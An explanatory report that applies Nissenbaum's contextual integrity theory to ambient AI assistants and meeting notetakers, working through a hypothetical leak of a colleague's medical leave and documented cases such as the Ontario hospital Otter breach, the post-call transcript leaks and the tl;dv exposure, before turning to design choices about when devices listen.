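# Contextual integrity for ambient AI assistants: what to record and what to share

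## Ambient assistants and the theory of contextual integrity

An ambient assistant is an AI system that listens to or watches ordinary activity without anyone addressing it each time, and turns what it picks up into notes, reminders or actions. Examples include meeting notetakers, listening pendants and wristbands, smart glasses and some home devices. Because they run in the background, they also capture speech that nobody meant for them, and somebody has to decide what they should capture, write down, keep and pass on. Contextual integrity (CI), a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, provides a common test for those decisions, which is whether the information flows according to the norms of the social context it came from.

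Ordinary smart speakers fall mostly outside the definition because they wait for a trigger word such as "Hey Siri" and treat what follows as a command. In *Use Case*, a short 2018 symposium paper, Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues considered future home assistants with no trigger word. They argued that without that cue, people would find it even harder to tell when a device is capturing sound, and the device would be considerably more likely to capture it when nobody expects it to. This affects both the user, who runs the assistant, and bystanders. A bystander here is anyone else whose speech or image the assistant captures, including a colleague in a meeting who knows that a notetaker is on.

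### Working steps and current products

An ambient assistant works in six steps, each using the output of the one before. Capture turns the sound of a room or call into a signal, and transcription turns the signal into text. Attribution assigns each stretch of text to a speaker. This is fairly easy on a video call where everyone has a separate connection, but much harder with a single microphone on a table or wrist, because the software has to group the audio by voice and then find a name for each group. In the summary step, a language model condenses the attributed text into decisions, tasks and dates, which also determines what is left out. Storage keeps some or all of the audio, transcript and summary. Distribution sends the result to people or other software, for example as an email to the invitees or a calendar entry. Errors in one step carry over into later ones. If attribution assigns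 one person's promise to another, the summary will contain a commitment that the named person never made.

As of December 2026, some ambient assistants are in everyday office use and others are still planned. AI notetakers, which transcribe and summarise meetings, may join a video call as a visible "bot" in the list of participants, or they may capture sound from a user's own device, where nobody else on the call sees them. Amazon, which bought the start-up Bee in 2025, announced two devices on 15 October 2026: Bee Frontier, a band for the wrist or clothing, and Bee Eclipse, a card that clings to the back of a phone. *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026) describes the Frontier as having two microphones, a button to control them and a light that shows when it is listening. It went on sale immediately for $74.99, with the $99.99 Eclipse to follow.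 *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026) adds that the devices listen to calls as well as conversations, can help draft emails from past discussions, and can use what a user mentions to suggest products on Amazon's home page. Meta is developing a clip-on pendant that records continuously and summarises meetings, and plans to start testing it in 2027, according to *What Meta's AI Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy* (Horsey, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* relays a July 2026 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, about a portable home device with a camera and no screen that would draw on its owner's emails and offer information unasked. OpenAI was aiming to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, though Apple's trade-secret lawsuit could delay it.

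A safeguard at one step may give no protection at the next. Amazon (2026) calls Bee private because it processes audio in real time and then deletes it. But the text remains, and Rao reports that users can open both transcripts and summaries in the Bee apps. Most of what people worry about in a recording (who said what, about whom) survives the deletion of the audio.

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

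*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) addresses public surveillance, the monitoring of people in places where anyone can see them, rather than meetings. Nissenbaum chose the problem because the leading theories of privacy handled it poorly. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of social life has its own standard of justice, and proposed that each also has its own norms for information. The theory starts from the premise that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow," as Zimmer (2005) writes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a summary of the article. These norms therefore apply in public places too. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critical law article, cites a finding that scientists who discuss the theory vary in how well they understand it but do not dissent from it.

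The 2004 version of the theory had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where that information may go next. For example, under norms of appropriateness, patients may tell a doctor about a physical complaint but not their salary. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, merged the two kinds after attempts to formalise the theory had shown that they served the same function. The fullest statement of the theory is her 2010 book, also called *Privacy in Context*. Internet2, a US university networking consortium, has collected long extracts from the book.

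In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum defines a context as a structured social setting, such as health care, education or the marketplace, with its own activities, roles, power structures, norms and internal values. The internal values are the ends the setting serves, and the rest makes little sense without them. Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space who reports in detail on who does what in a hospital. The audience at home still cannot understand these activities, because the visitor left out that hospitals exist to relieve illness.

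A context is a social domain, such as medicine or the workplace, so a video call is not one. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) examined four readings of "context" that were under discussion after the White House endorsed "respect for context" in 2012: a technical platform, an industry, a business model and a social domain. She argued that only the last would change anything. Under that reading, a notetaker in a project meeting is subject to the norms of the workplace, and one in a remote consultation to those of medicine, whichever software connects the call. If business models defined contexts instead, a company that sells automatic summaries would set the norms for those summaries by selling them.

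Norms apply to information flows. A flow is a single transfer of information, described by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Senders, recipients and subjects are identified by their roles, such as physician or line manager. Egelman, in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity*, says that each context has its own vocabulary of actors and information types. The same question can therefore be appropriate in one context and inappropriate in another. In Nissenbaum's example, someone on a date may ask about marital status, but a personnel officer should not ask a candidate for a bank job about it.

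She considers the transmission principle probably the most distinctive part of the theory. A familiar example is confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on. The 2010 book lists others, including reciprocity (friends confide in each other, but physicians don't confide in their patients), need, entitlement, compulsion, notice, consent and sale. Voting shows how much the right rule depends on the transmission principle and on people's roles. Citizens vote in secret to protect equal voice, while members of parliament vote openly, partly so that the public can hold them accountable. The type of information is much the same in both cases, so the right rule can't be worked out from the type alone.

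### The two-stage test

The theory can be used to test a new practice. The 2010 book sets out nine steps in two stages. In the first stage, the analyst describes the practice as a set of information flows, identifies the prevailing context, specifies the subjects, senders, recipients and transmission principles, and compares the result with existing norms. If the actors, information types or transmission principles have changed, the practice is a prima facie violation, which is a presumption against it that argument can still overturn.

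In the second stage, the analyst makes that argument by examining harms, threats to autonomy, and effects on power and fairness, and then how the practice affects the values and ends of the context itself. A practice that serves those ends better than the old one may be justified even though it broke the old norm. The book's example is disease reporting, in which a physician departs from strict patient confidentiality by informing public health officials of certain infections. Nissenbaum accepts the departure because reporting supports the values of health care, so there is no need to trade one patient's interests against everyone else's.

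Critics consider the first stage inherently conservative because it flags any departure from habit. Nissenbaum partly agrees but replies that a flagged departure calls for suspicion and inquiry, after which people may well embrace the change.

For ambient assistants, the opposite worry may be larger. The first stage needs settled norms for comparison. Meetings have them because people have long taken minutes, but there are hardly any for a wristband that transcribes a dinner with friends, and the firms that sell the wristband can help shape them. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a talk in which Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University called this weakness "context gaming", where organisations shape users' expectations, or exploit cues in the setting, until a questionable flow looks acceptable. If notetakers become so common that everyone expects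 one, the first stage will gradually stop flagging them. Any objection would then have to come from the second stage, and people disagree about the purposes of a meeting far more readily than about whether someone was recording it.

### Neither secrecy nor consent

Two simpler ideas of privacy compete with contextual integrity. The first is that privacy is secrecy, so every fact is either private or public, and a private fact stops being private once its owner tells others. The 2010 book rejects the inference that information shared with anyone is "up for grabs". Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, observes that many people would not mind if their doctor shared their medical records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Malkin and colleagues apply this reasoning to passive listening and conclude that no conversation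 can simply be labeled "private". What the assistant should do with a conversation depends on who would receive which part.

The secrecy view has some merit. Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan, whose talk Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider also summarise, pointed out that privacy disputes often come down to whether a flow should stop. That is true of many disputes over recording, and an assistant with its microphone off can't leak what was said. But it also can't produce minutes for people who missed the meeting and may have every right to know what was decided. Under a rule that only stops flows, leaving those people uninformed can't count as a failure.

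The second idea is that privacy is control, which in practice means consent. In CI, consent is one transmission principle among many. A witness under oath is compelled to answer, and that flow of information may still be proper. Consent also tends to be weaker than it looks. In a 2011 paper on online privacy, Nissenbaum argued for substantive, context-specific norms for what websites may collect and with whom they may share it. *The danger of contextual integrity* quotes her remark in that paper that people do not read privacy policies and "do not understand them when they do". The same problem arises with ambient devices. For *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older adults who were becoming experienced users of voice assistants, and found that they did not know who could access their data. The sample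 is small, but the participants had the device at home and some practice in using it.

With wearables, consent may also come from the wrong person. Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division, told Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, that Bee's consent prompt and indicator light reach the wearer but not the people nearby. Amazon responded by pointing to an automatic shut-off and to reminders that users should ask permission. Those reminders still rely on the person who wants the recording to get the bystander's consent. In a workplace, even consent given to a direct request may not be free. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider list workplace pressure and institutional requirements among the constraints on individual choice, and a junior employee whose manager asks "does anyone mind if I record?" faces roughly those constraints.

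### Why recording is already a new flow

Nissenbaum's comparison of two kinds of toll plaza suggests that an assistant that transcribes a conversation moves information even if nobody ever shares the transcript. Toll collectors who took cash saw every car, but they did not know the drivers, and their memories were patchy, local and short-lived. An electronic tag transmits the vehicle's identity to a reader connected to a database of past trips and card details. That record is complete, permanent and central, and many people who were never at the plaza can access it. Nissenbaum treats the electronic system as a different set of flows, even though drivers were in public view in both cases.

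Talk in a room is much like the cash booth, because those present hear it, remember the gist and forget most of the wording. A transcript keeps the wording, attaches names to it, makes it searchable and can be read by people who weren't there. Storage alone can give these people access, without anyone deciding to share anything. Amazon's Alexa voice assistant by default saves a person's interactions to the Amazon account behind the device, including background noise and whatever people said after an accidental activation. Cuadra and colleagues note that anyone with the password can access these saved interactions, whether a child, a grandchild or a technical helper. Outsiders with legal powers may also get access. Malkin and colleagues noted in 2018 that law enforcement had requested smart-speaker data for investigations.

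Good security reduces the number of recipients. Rao reports Amazon's claim that Bee's data is kept in a secure environment that nobody, including Amazon, can access. If the claim is true, Amazon is not a recipient, but the wearer still receives a text of what other people said.

None of the five parameters covers how long information lasts. This gives some force to the objection that the wearer heard the conversation anyway, so recording it changes neither the recipient nor the information and only improves the wearer's memory. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider similarly observe that the standard parameters lack a time dimension for AI-generated predictions. Durability probably fits best under the transmission principle. People who chat over lunch speak on the understanding that listeners will remember what they can. Being recorded is a different condition, and many people would say something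 else, or nothing, if they knew it applied. This reading is close to Nissenbaum's, since she counts permanence among the differences at the toll plaza.

A prima facie violation is only a presumption, and in some settings recording is not even a prima facie violation. At a formal board meeting, everybody expects minutes. The norm there covers on-record speech, meaning speech that those present would accept in the lasting record of the occasion. The minute-taker leaves out the rest, such as a joke, an aside about a client, or a remark about somebody's divorce. An AI notetaker that keeps a full transcript departs from that norm, even where it replaces a human minute-taker, because it also captures off-record speech and postpones the selection to a later step or skips it.

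### The project meeting

For example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev hold a project meeting with an AI notetaker running. Their manager was invited but does not attend. Dev leaves at minute 30. Ana then mentions to Ben and Chloe that she has requested medical leave. After the meeting, the notetaker emails everyone who was invited a summary that includes Ana's request.

Suppose that Ana spoke in confidence. As five-part tuples, in the order (sender; recipient; subject; information type; transmission principle), the two flows are:

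Intended flow: (Ana; Ben and Chloe; Ana; request for medical leave; in confidence, among those present)

Actual flow: (the assistant; Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and the manager; Ana; request for medical leave; automatically, to everyone invited)

The sender, recipient and transmission principle changed, while the subject and information type stayed the same. The email is a leak because the information reached people whom the norms of its original context exclude. A check on content alone would have trouble catching it, since the same words about the same person were acceptable at minute 31.

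It is not obvious who the sender is. The assistant transmitted the email, but somebody switched the assistant on and a company set its defaults. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report a discussion, with Nissenbaum on the panel, of how AI agents complicate the usual understanding of senders, receivers, permissions and accountability. In this case, Ana never sent anything to her manager, and it is unclear whom she should complain to. The flow also began before the email, when her words passed into the assistant's record under no condition that she had set. The email drew on that record, so if the assistant had stopped listening, or dropped the remark before it wrote the summary, there would have been nothing to send.

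The email therefore fails the first stage of the test. At the second stage, there is a reason to send it, since Dev and the manager have to plan the project and need to know that a member of the team will be away. But "Ana may be away for some weeks" would serve that purpose equally well, once Ana was ready for them to hear it. That version changes the information type from a health matter to a scheduling matter. The medical reason adds little to the planning, and the email gives it to a person with power over Ana's pay and prospects. Sharing it could also harm the team's meetings. Nissenbaum defends medical confidentiality partly because people with a stigmatised condition might otherwise not seek care. A similar but milder effect applies at work, where colleagues who learn that every remark reaches the manager will stop making some of them, including useful ones.

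The rest of the summary may be appropriate to share. If the group agreed on a new deadline at minute 40, Dev and the manager should hear about it, and they wouldn't if the assistant withheld the whole summary to protect Ana. Asking what is secret doesn't help distinguish the deadline from Ana's leave, since she had already told two people about her leave. Asking what people consented to helps little more, since all four may have accepted the notetaker at the start of the meeting, when Ana was probably thinking about deadlines too.

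It is also not wrong in itself for the manager to know. Ana may have to tell the manager about the leave through the ordinary procedure, and that flow (Ana; the manager; Ana; request for medical leave; as a formal request) shares its subject, its information type and one recipient with the email. Dev's position is less clear. Ana may have been happy to say it in front of him, and he left by coincidence, or she may have waited until he had gone. The transcript would be the same in both cases. Malkin and colleagues asked whether one conversation can belong to several contexts at once, and whether the people in it can see the context differently. Ben might have thought they were planning the project while Ana thought she was confiding in friends, and an assistant that has only their words to go on must still decide whether to include what she said in the summary.

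## How recording errors have played out at work

The documented errors resemble the email about Ana's medical leave. An AI notetaker records a conversation meant for a few people, and the text reaches someone else. In most cases, nobody broke into a system and the software worked as configured. The cases differ in which step went wrong, and so in what could have prevented the error.

### Recordings the speakers did not expect

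On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met by video for hepatology rounds, a meeting to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI notetaker that the hospital had not approved, joined the call and recorded it. The hospital found out when Otter automatically emailed the people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript. The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

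The best account of the causes is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital under file number HR24-00691. The physician had used a personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left, so the rounds stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device, and the tool used the calendar link to join the meeting.

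An old calendar entry does little harm when only a person can act on it, since most people won't turn up to a former employer's meetings. But when software acts on every entry, an old one becomes a standing permission to attend. The law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Otter can find a meeting, join it, transcribe it and share the result without any direct action by the user. Otter told Gizmodo, in *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*, that it "does not initiate recordings on its own" and that users must obtain any permission they need. Both descriptions can be true if connecting a calendar counts as starting every later recording. But in that case, the person who decided to record the rounds no longer worked there, and he may not have had that meeting in mind.

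The email was addressed to 65 people. Of these, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The transcript included the names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment of seven patients at the hospital.

The first failure in this case was the recording itself. Physicians normally discuss patients with colleagues, and the email mostly repeated what those who attended had already heard. The recipients clearly changed, since they now included Otter (which held the recording), the former physician, and possibly some of the 12, depending on when they left. The transmission principle also changed, from discussion among clinicians for patient care to an automatic email sent to an out-of-date list.

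The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation, told recipients to delete the email, blocked AI transcription tools on its own network and rewrote its training and policies. Staff must now check the participant list for unapproved tools before they discuss patients. On 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and wrote to the five patients who were still alive. It sent a copy to the estate trustee of one of the two who had died. The other had no known trustee, so the hospital put the letter in that patient's health record.

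Otter's own copy was harder to deal with. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete it, and he did not respond. In October 2025, thirteen months after the rounds, the commissioner's office told the hospital to send Otter a formal deletion request itself, which it should have done at the start. The office also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff's access, including their calendar invitations, and a virtual lobby for every meeting about patients, where the host admits each participant by hand. The lobby fits this breach better than the network block, which stops people on the premises from using such tools. Here the tool joined from outside, through the account of someone who had already left.

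Muting yourself in a meeting doesn't always keep your remarks out of the transcript. The Washington Post's *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (2024) includes an account from Isaac Naor, a software designer in Los Angeles. He said he received an Otter transcript after a Zoom meeting that included remarks the other participant had made about him while she was muted. She didn't know they had been transcribed, and he felt too uncomfortable to tell her.

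According to the Post, Otter captures sound in two ways. The bot that joins a call receives only the call's audio, so it doesn't hear muted participants. If a user starts a recording manually, Otter records from the device's microphone and speakers, even when the user is muted in Zoom. Naor's account matches the second method, and the recording device was probably the woman's own.

This was also a failure of capture, but here the information was about the person who wrongly received it. A rule that people may always see information about themselves would have allowed this person to see the transcript. Under CI it is a leak, because the woman muted herself on the condition that the person on the call would not hear what she said.

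### The whole transcript for people who heard part of the meeting

Three days after the Ontario rounds, the AI researcher and engineer Alex Bilzerian posted on X about a Zoom call with a venture capital firm, which had used Otter to record it. After Bilzerian logged off, the investors kept talking, and Otter then emailed him a transcript that included hours of their conversation. According to UC Today, the post drew more than five million views. Bilzerian told the Post that the investors had discussed their firm's "strategic failures and cooked metrics". They apologised profusely when he told them about the transcript, but he ended the deal. He would not name them, so his is the only account of what they said.

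Lake (2024), in *AI assistants are ratting you out for badmouthing your coworkers*, quotes a reply from another X user, Dean Julius, whose wife had just had a similar experience with a grant meeting. Some people stayed on the call to discuss the meeting privately, and everyone received the recording.

Otter replied to Bilzerian that users "have full control over conversation sharing permissions". The investors could have turned off automatic sharing or limited it to people with the same workplace email domain. Either setting would probably have kept the transcript from Bilzerian, who was an outsider. The domain limit would not have helped Ana, whose manager and colleagues presumably share her domain.

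The failure here was in distribution, and the parameter that changed was again the recipient. Bilzerian was a proper recipient of everything recorded before he logged off and of nothing recorded after, but the software used one recipient list for the whole recording. The Post confirms that automatic sharing works this way when it is on for all participants. Hatim Rahman, who studies AI's effects on work at Northwestern University, told the newspaper that users might well make the "very reasonable assumption" that the software detects who has left and withholds the rest from them. He thought the software's makers had as much responsibility as users to prevent such surprises.

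A personnel case from 2025 followed the same course. Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist, had worked for Marathon Engineering in New Jersey for less than three months when three company representatives dismissed her by video call on 3 February 2025. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call* (2026) recounts the events as described in her complaint. An administrator had switched on Fireflies.ai, another AI notetaker. After being told that things were not "working out", Waninger left the call. The others then discussed the ideal person for her job, and one hoped for "a relatively strapping young man". Fireflies later emailed her a link to the transcript. She sued for sex discrimination on 12 August 2026, and no court has yet ruled on her allegations.

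The quotation may also need checking. FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* (2026) treats the document as an AI-generated summary that may not be word for word, and doubts that a court would accept it without testing the tool's reliability. Most other commentary calls it a transcript. The difference matters because much of the claim depends on a few words, and an error in transcribing or attributing them could change who appears to have said what. FordHarrison adds that even an inadmissible record could lead the other side to new witnesses.

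The law firm Parker Poe observes in *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) that the notetaker did what the company had configured it to do. The firm argues that the lawsuit would not have happened without both the email and the remark, but it puts more weight on the remark.

Bilzerian learned something useful about a firm he was about to do business with, and Waninger may have obtained evidence of unlawful treatment. The first stage of the CI test still counts both emails as leaks, because managers who discuss a vacancy do not expect the person they have just dismissed to read the discussion. The second stage is less clear, because fair treatment is one of the purposes of workplace norms, and private talk among managers can conceal discrimination. But it is hard to defend the practice on the basis of one useful result, since a notetaker that sends every post-meeting conversation to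 the person who has left will also disclose lawful deliberations and other employees' affairs. Courts can already obtain such evidence more selectively by ordering its disclosure in a lawsuit.

### Stored records and the tl;dv exposure

A recording can reach the wrong people because of where it is stored, even if nobody sends it. Will Andre, a cybersecurity consultant, told the Post that in an earlier marketing job he came across a video of his bosses deciding whom to lay off. The meeting software had automatically saved a copy to the company's public server, so a discussion among a few executives became available to anyone who looked there. Andre pretended he had never seen the video.

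The largest documented exposure, at the AI notetaker tl;dv, also began in storage. In *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)*, the pseudonymous security researcher bobdahacker (2026) found that one part of the company's database did not separate customers' data, so anyone with a free account could query the meeting records of every other account. Each record contained the organiser's email address, the meeting times, the recording status and an ID for joining the call. The researcher counted 181,874 records from 84,312 users, including records of government meetings from 23 countries.

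The records did not contain what people had said, but a stranger could use them to listen to meetings in progress, of which there were around 1,000 at any one time. To demonstrate this, the researcher joined two uninvited. One was a Malaysian education ministry presentation with more than 157 participants, and the other was a call in which students at a US university were building an app.

The company disputes part of this account. In tl;dv's *Our thoughts on the darkreading.com article*, its chief technology officer, Allan Bettarel, confirmed that meeting IDs and email addresses had been accessible but said that recordings, transcripts and notes were not stored in that part of the system. The researcher's post, published on 4 August 2026, describes a single flaw, reported on 28 January and still open in late July. Bettarel described two separate flaws, and said tl;dv fixed the first months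 earlier and the second within 24 hours of discovering it. The company's outside testers have attested to this in a document that customers can request.

The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher who can still get in by some route will reasonably say the problem isn't fixed. But the researcher also quotes a tl;dv contact who wrote on 19 February that the work "needs some time", and reports that follow-ups in March and July got no reply. Bettarel took full responsibility for the poor communication.

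According to Bettarel, the organisers had manually admitted the researcher to the live calls under a name they did not recognise. The Ontario commissioner recommended this kind of manual check. It probably works better for a dozen hepatologists who know each other than for a presentation to 157 people, where the host is unlikely to recognise every name.

In CI terms, the exposure changed the recipients from the people on a call to anyone with a free account. It was a security failure and involved no misjudgement about the speech. Nobody at tl;dv decided that strangers should see the Malaysian ministry's meetings, and an assistant that understood workplace norms perfectly would not have prevented the exposure. The remedy is an access rule, which the researcher said tl;dv already had for its other collections, including transcripts and recordings. In Bilzerian's case, Otter's access controls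 apparently worked, and the transcript went only to a person on the list. The mistake was to treat him as a proper recipient of the whole conversation. The Ontario breach involved both kinds of failure, since the hospital's access list was outdated and a calendar entry was enough to make the tool record.

One part of the tl;dv affair does raise a question of norms. The researcher checked 27,334 meetings and found that more than 1,000 were public, which exposed the addresses of 715 invitees. The company replied that public sharing is off by default, and that these users had chosen to let anyone with the link see the content. But people who share a link usually expect it to reach the recipients and perhaps their colleagues. They are unlikely to expect strangers to collect meeting IDs from a database and try each one. The same sharing setting allowed both kinds of access, though the transmission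 principle was different. Bettarel conceded something close to this, writing that "public" can mean different things to different users.

### How often it happens

Nobody has published a rate for these errors, and the known cases can't be used to estimate one. They came to light because a recipient spoke up, a dismissed employee sued, a hospital reported itself or a researcher went looking, and there is no count of the recordings they were drawn from. NHPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) gives Otter's own count of more than 1 billion meetings since 2016. If one in a million of those meetings had sent private talk to the wrong person, there would be about 1,000 cases from Otter alone. A handful of news stories is consistent with that rate, but also with rates far higher or lower.

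Journalists prefer dramatic stories, so the known cases are probably worse than average. Many others never become public, because the recipient is embarrassed or has something to lose. Naor told the press but not the woman who had talked about him, and Andre kept quiet at the time. The AI Incident Database, the main public catalogue of AI failures, files the Ontario letter and the Post's article under the same incident, so the number of entries doesn't show how many cases there have been.

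Employment lawyers see some cases that others don't. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Joe Lazzarotti of the law firm Jackson Lewis is advising more and more companies on notetaker mishaps. That suggests mishaps are increasing, but not necessarily that the risk per meeting is, since the number of recorded meetings has presumably risen too.

The sample also favours errors where a notetaker wrongly keeps off-record speech over errors where it wrongly drops on-record speech that people will need later. The cases about what people said, from the hepatology rounds to the dismissal call, all involve records that kept or passed on too much. Someone who receives a private remark by mistake can see that something is wrong, but a colleague who reads a summary with a decision missing has no reason to suspect it. Such omissions could therefore be common and still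 produce no news stories.

### Whether people speak less freely

A recording can also do harm without leaking, by making people hold back. Rob Bezdjian, who owns a small events business in Salt Lake City, told the Post about a call with potential investors who insisted on using Otter. He didn't want his proprietary ideas recorded, so he left out some details, and the deal fell through. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, says he won't discuss anything of substance until the notetaker is off, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story. Cooley GO's *AI Note-Taking in the Boardroom* predicts the same effect on company directors, who may avoid difficult questions or keep their disagreement to themselves.

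These are two anecdotes and an argument, and lawyers have professional reasons to be unusually careful. Stoller reports contrary figures from a study by Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, with the organisational behaviour expert Rebecca Hinds. It found that in recorded meetings, employees without management duties spoke nearly as much as managers, and women participated 9% more than men.

Those figures compare groups of people within recorded meetings, so they can't show whether the same people would have spoken more, or differently, without a recorder. They also measure how much people talk, so they would miss what Bezdjian left out on the investor call, where he presumably talked a good deal. A better test would randomly assign similar meetings to run with or without a notetaker, then ask participants in private what they had held back.

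Guarded speech may also do some good. Stoller's article advises employers to teach staff that a recorded meeting is closer to a written document than to a private conversation. A manager who took that advice might not have made the remark that Waninger alleges, but the same caution could stop a junior engineer from saying that a deadline is unrealistic.

### The argument over using notetakers at all

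Amy Dufrane, chief executive of HRCI, which trains and certifies human resources staff, told the Associated Press that companies should not use AI notetakers at all. The Employer Handbook would keep them out of dismissal meetings and calls with lawyers, because a transcript adds little to a dismissal and creates a detailed record that may be passed on. Lawyers also worry that sharing a conversation with an outside company's software could make a client lose the confidentiality that normally protects legal advice. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports that US courts have so far disagreed about whether similar protections cover material made with AI tools.

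The objection closest to contextual integrity is that a transcript keeps what a minute-taker would leave out. *All those AI notetakers* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) mentions jokes, asides and statements that the speaker quickly corrected. Kellblog's *Board Meetings* imagines a board debating an acquisition. The approved minutes record that management presented the proposal and a discussion followed. The transcript contains 45 minutes of speculation, half-finished thoughts and objections that directors raised only to test the plan. A reader who wasn't there could easily mistake one of those objections for a director's real opinion.

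This can happen without any decision by the board. *Director Notes* (2025) relays a case from the lawyer Anne Lockner in which a board member logged in to an online meeting but did not take part. An AI assistant was used instead to prepare a summary, which the member would review and which would later go to all the participants. The post describes no leak, but the member's software would have produced an account of the meeting that nobody present had written.

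Some of the concern is that minutes may be used as evidence in court. Doug Raymond, a corporate lawyer quoted in ABA Journal, wants them to be accurate in that event but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like". The board has a fair interest in that, since minutes are useful partly because they are selective. Shareholders or a court might prefer a record of the 45 minutes of objections, which would show whether the directors had examined the acquisition properly. A board could also use the argument for omitting devil's advocacy to omit warnings it ignored.

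Defenders of AI notetakers point first to saved time, since the tools can send a recap and a task list within seconds of a meeting ending. Contrary Research cites Otter's claim that 62% of its users save at least four hours a week. Otter has an interest in that figure, but even half that saving would be large for people who spend much of the week in meetings. Monge IT Consulting's *Watch What You Say in AI-Recorded Meetings* (2025) adds that people can attend to the discussion instead of writing, and some users call the tools life-changing. A deaf colleague, or one whose disability makes it hard to listen and take notes at once, may need a transcript to take full part in the meeting. A blanket ban takes that away unless the employer provides an alternative.

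A transcript can also make minutes more accurate, but only if someone checks the wording of decisions against it instead of relying on memory. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) recommends reviewing transcripts and summaries for accuracy and completeness, approving tools in advance, turning off automatic sharing and restricting recording in sensitive discussions. With these safeguards, the law firm sees no reason to avoid the technology altogether, and Parker Poe also advises against a ban.

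These conditions give the objectors much of what they want for dismissals and legal advice, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about ordinary meetings and whether companies can enforce the conditions. Heaton (2026), in *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them*, notes that notetakers cost almost nothing and that employees can start using them without asking anybody. Employers can't enforce a policy on a tool they don't know about, and the Ontario tool belonged to a former employee.

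Absent colleagues are among those who benefit most from the summary, since it tells them what they missed. Monge IT Consulting points out that they may also have been the topic of discussion. If Ana's manager had skipped the meeting and the team had spent ten minutes complaining about the manager's habit of moving deadlines, the same automatic email would have sent the manager both the new deadline and the complaints.

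## Deciding when to listen and whose voice to capture

Several of these errors began when a microphone was on without the speakers' knowledge or stayed on after one of them had left. Designers can limit what an assistant captures by restricting either when it listens or whose voice it keeps. How well a restriction protects bystanders depends largely on who controls it and whether anyone else can tell that it is working.

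### Wake words, buttons and calendars

A wake word, the phrase that activates a smart speaker, also alerts everyone in the room who hears it. Kim, Fawwaz and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to cameras in *VueBuds*. They built wireless earbuds with cameras that switch on when the wearer says "Hey Vue" and go idle after three seconds of streaming. They set that limit to save battery, but it also reduces how much of a bystander's activity the cameras capture. The spoken phrase is nearly the only warning a bystander gets. The designers rate their earbuds "low" for signalling capture to others, below smart glasses and well below body-worn cameras.

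Wake words usually fail through false activation, when the device responds to something that only sounded like its name. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) reports that some participants' voice assistants had interrupted a conversation to answer a question nobody had asked. Wake words also suit an ambient assistant poorly because much of its value lies in catching details such as a deadline mentioned in passing, and people don't say a wake word before mentioning them.

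With a manual start and stop, the user decides when the assistant listens, and the assistant hears the whole conversation. Other people may or may not see the user press something. The main weakness is that the user may forget to stop it. Five participants in the 2022 study said they would forget to turn continuous listening off, and the investors on Bilzerian's call apparently did forget.

Employees still seem to want a button for starting and stopping the recording. For *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) built a prototype that records and summarises meetings, let engineers in car-industry development departments try it, and received 42 survey replies. The engineers rated four privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important). Easy starting and stopping of the recording averaged 1.76, automatic removal of personal data 1.87, and compulsory human approval of the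 minutes and deletion of the recording 2.58 each. The top two are too close to rank, because only 38 people answered and their opinions varied widely.

Most of the engineers would agree to have meetings recorded for the minutes if the software deleted the audio afterwards. Their most common objection, which 12 raised, was that meetings contain personal or confidential information. Four said that recording inhibits open discussion, and four said that it preserves remarks that people didn't mean to put on record.

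The survey item did not specify who should control the button. If it is on the organiser's laptop, it helps Ana only if she is willing to ask for a pause, and asking would reveal that she was about to say something sensitive. Baeuerle and colleagues suggest recording only presentations and taking notes on the discussion by hand, which would spare people from asking. This would have kept Ana's remark out of the recording, but the deadline the group agreed at minute 40 would also have been lost unless somebody wrote it down.

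When an assistant joins meetings automatically from a calendar, the decision to listen is made outside the meeting, by whoever connected the calendar. Others can notice the bot if they check the participant list, but a calendar entry can remain after the reason for it is gone, as happened at the Ontario hospital.

### Capture from the user's own device

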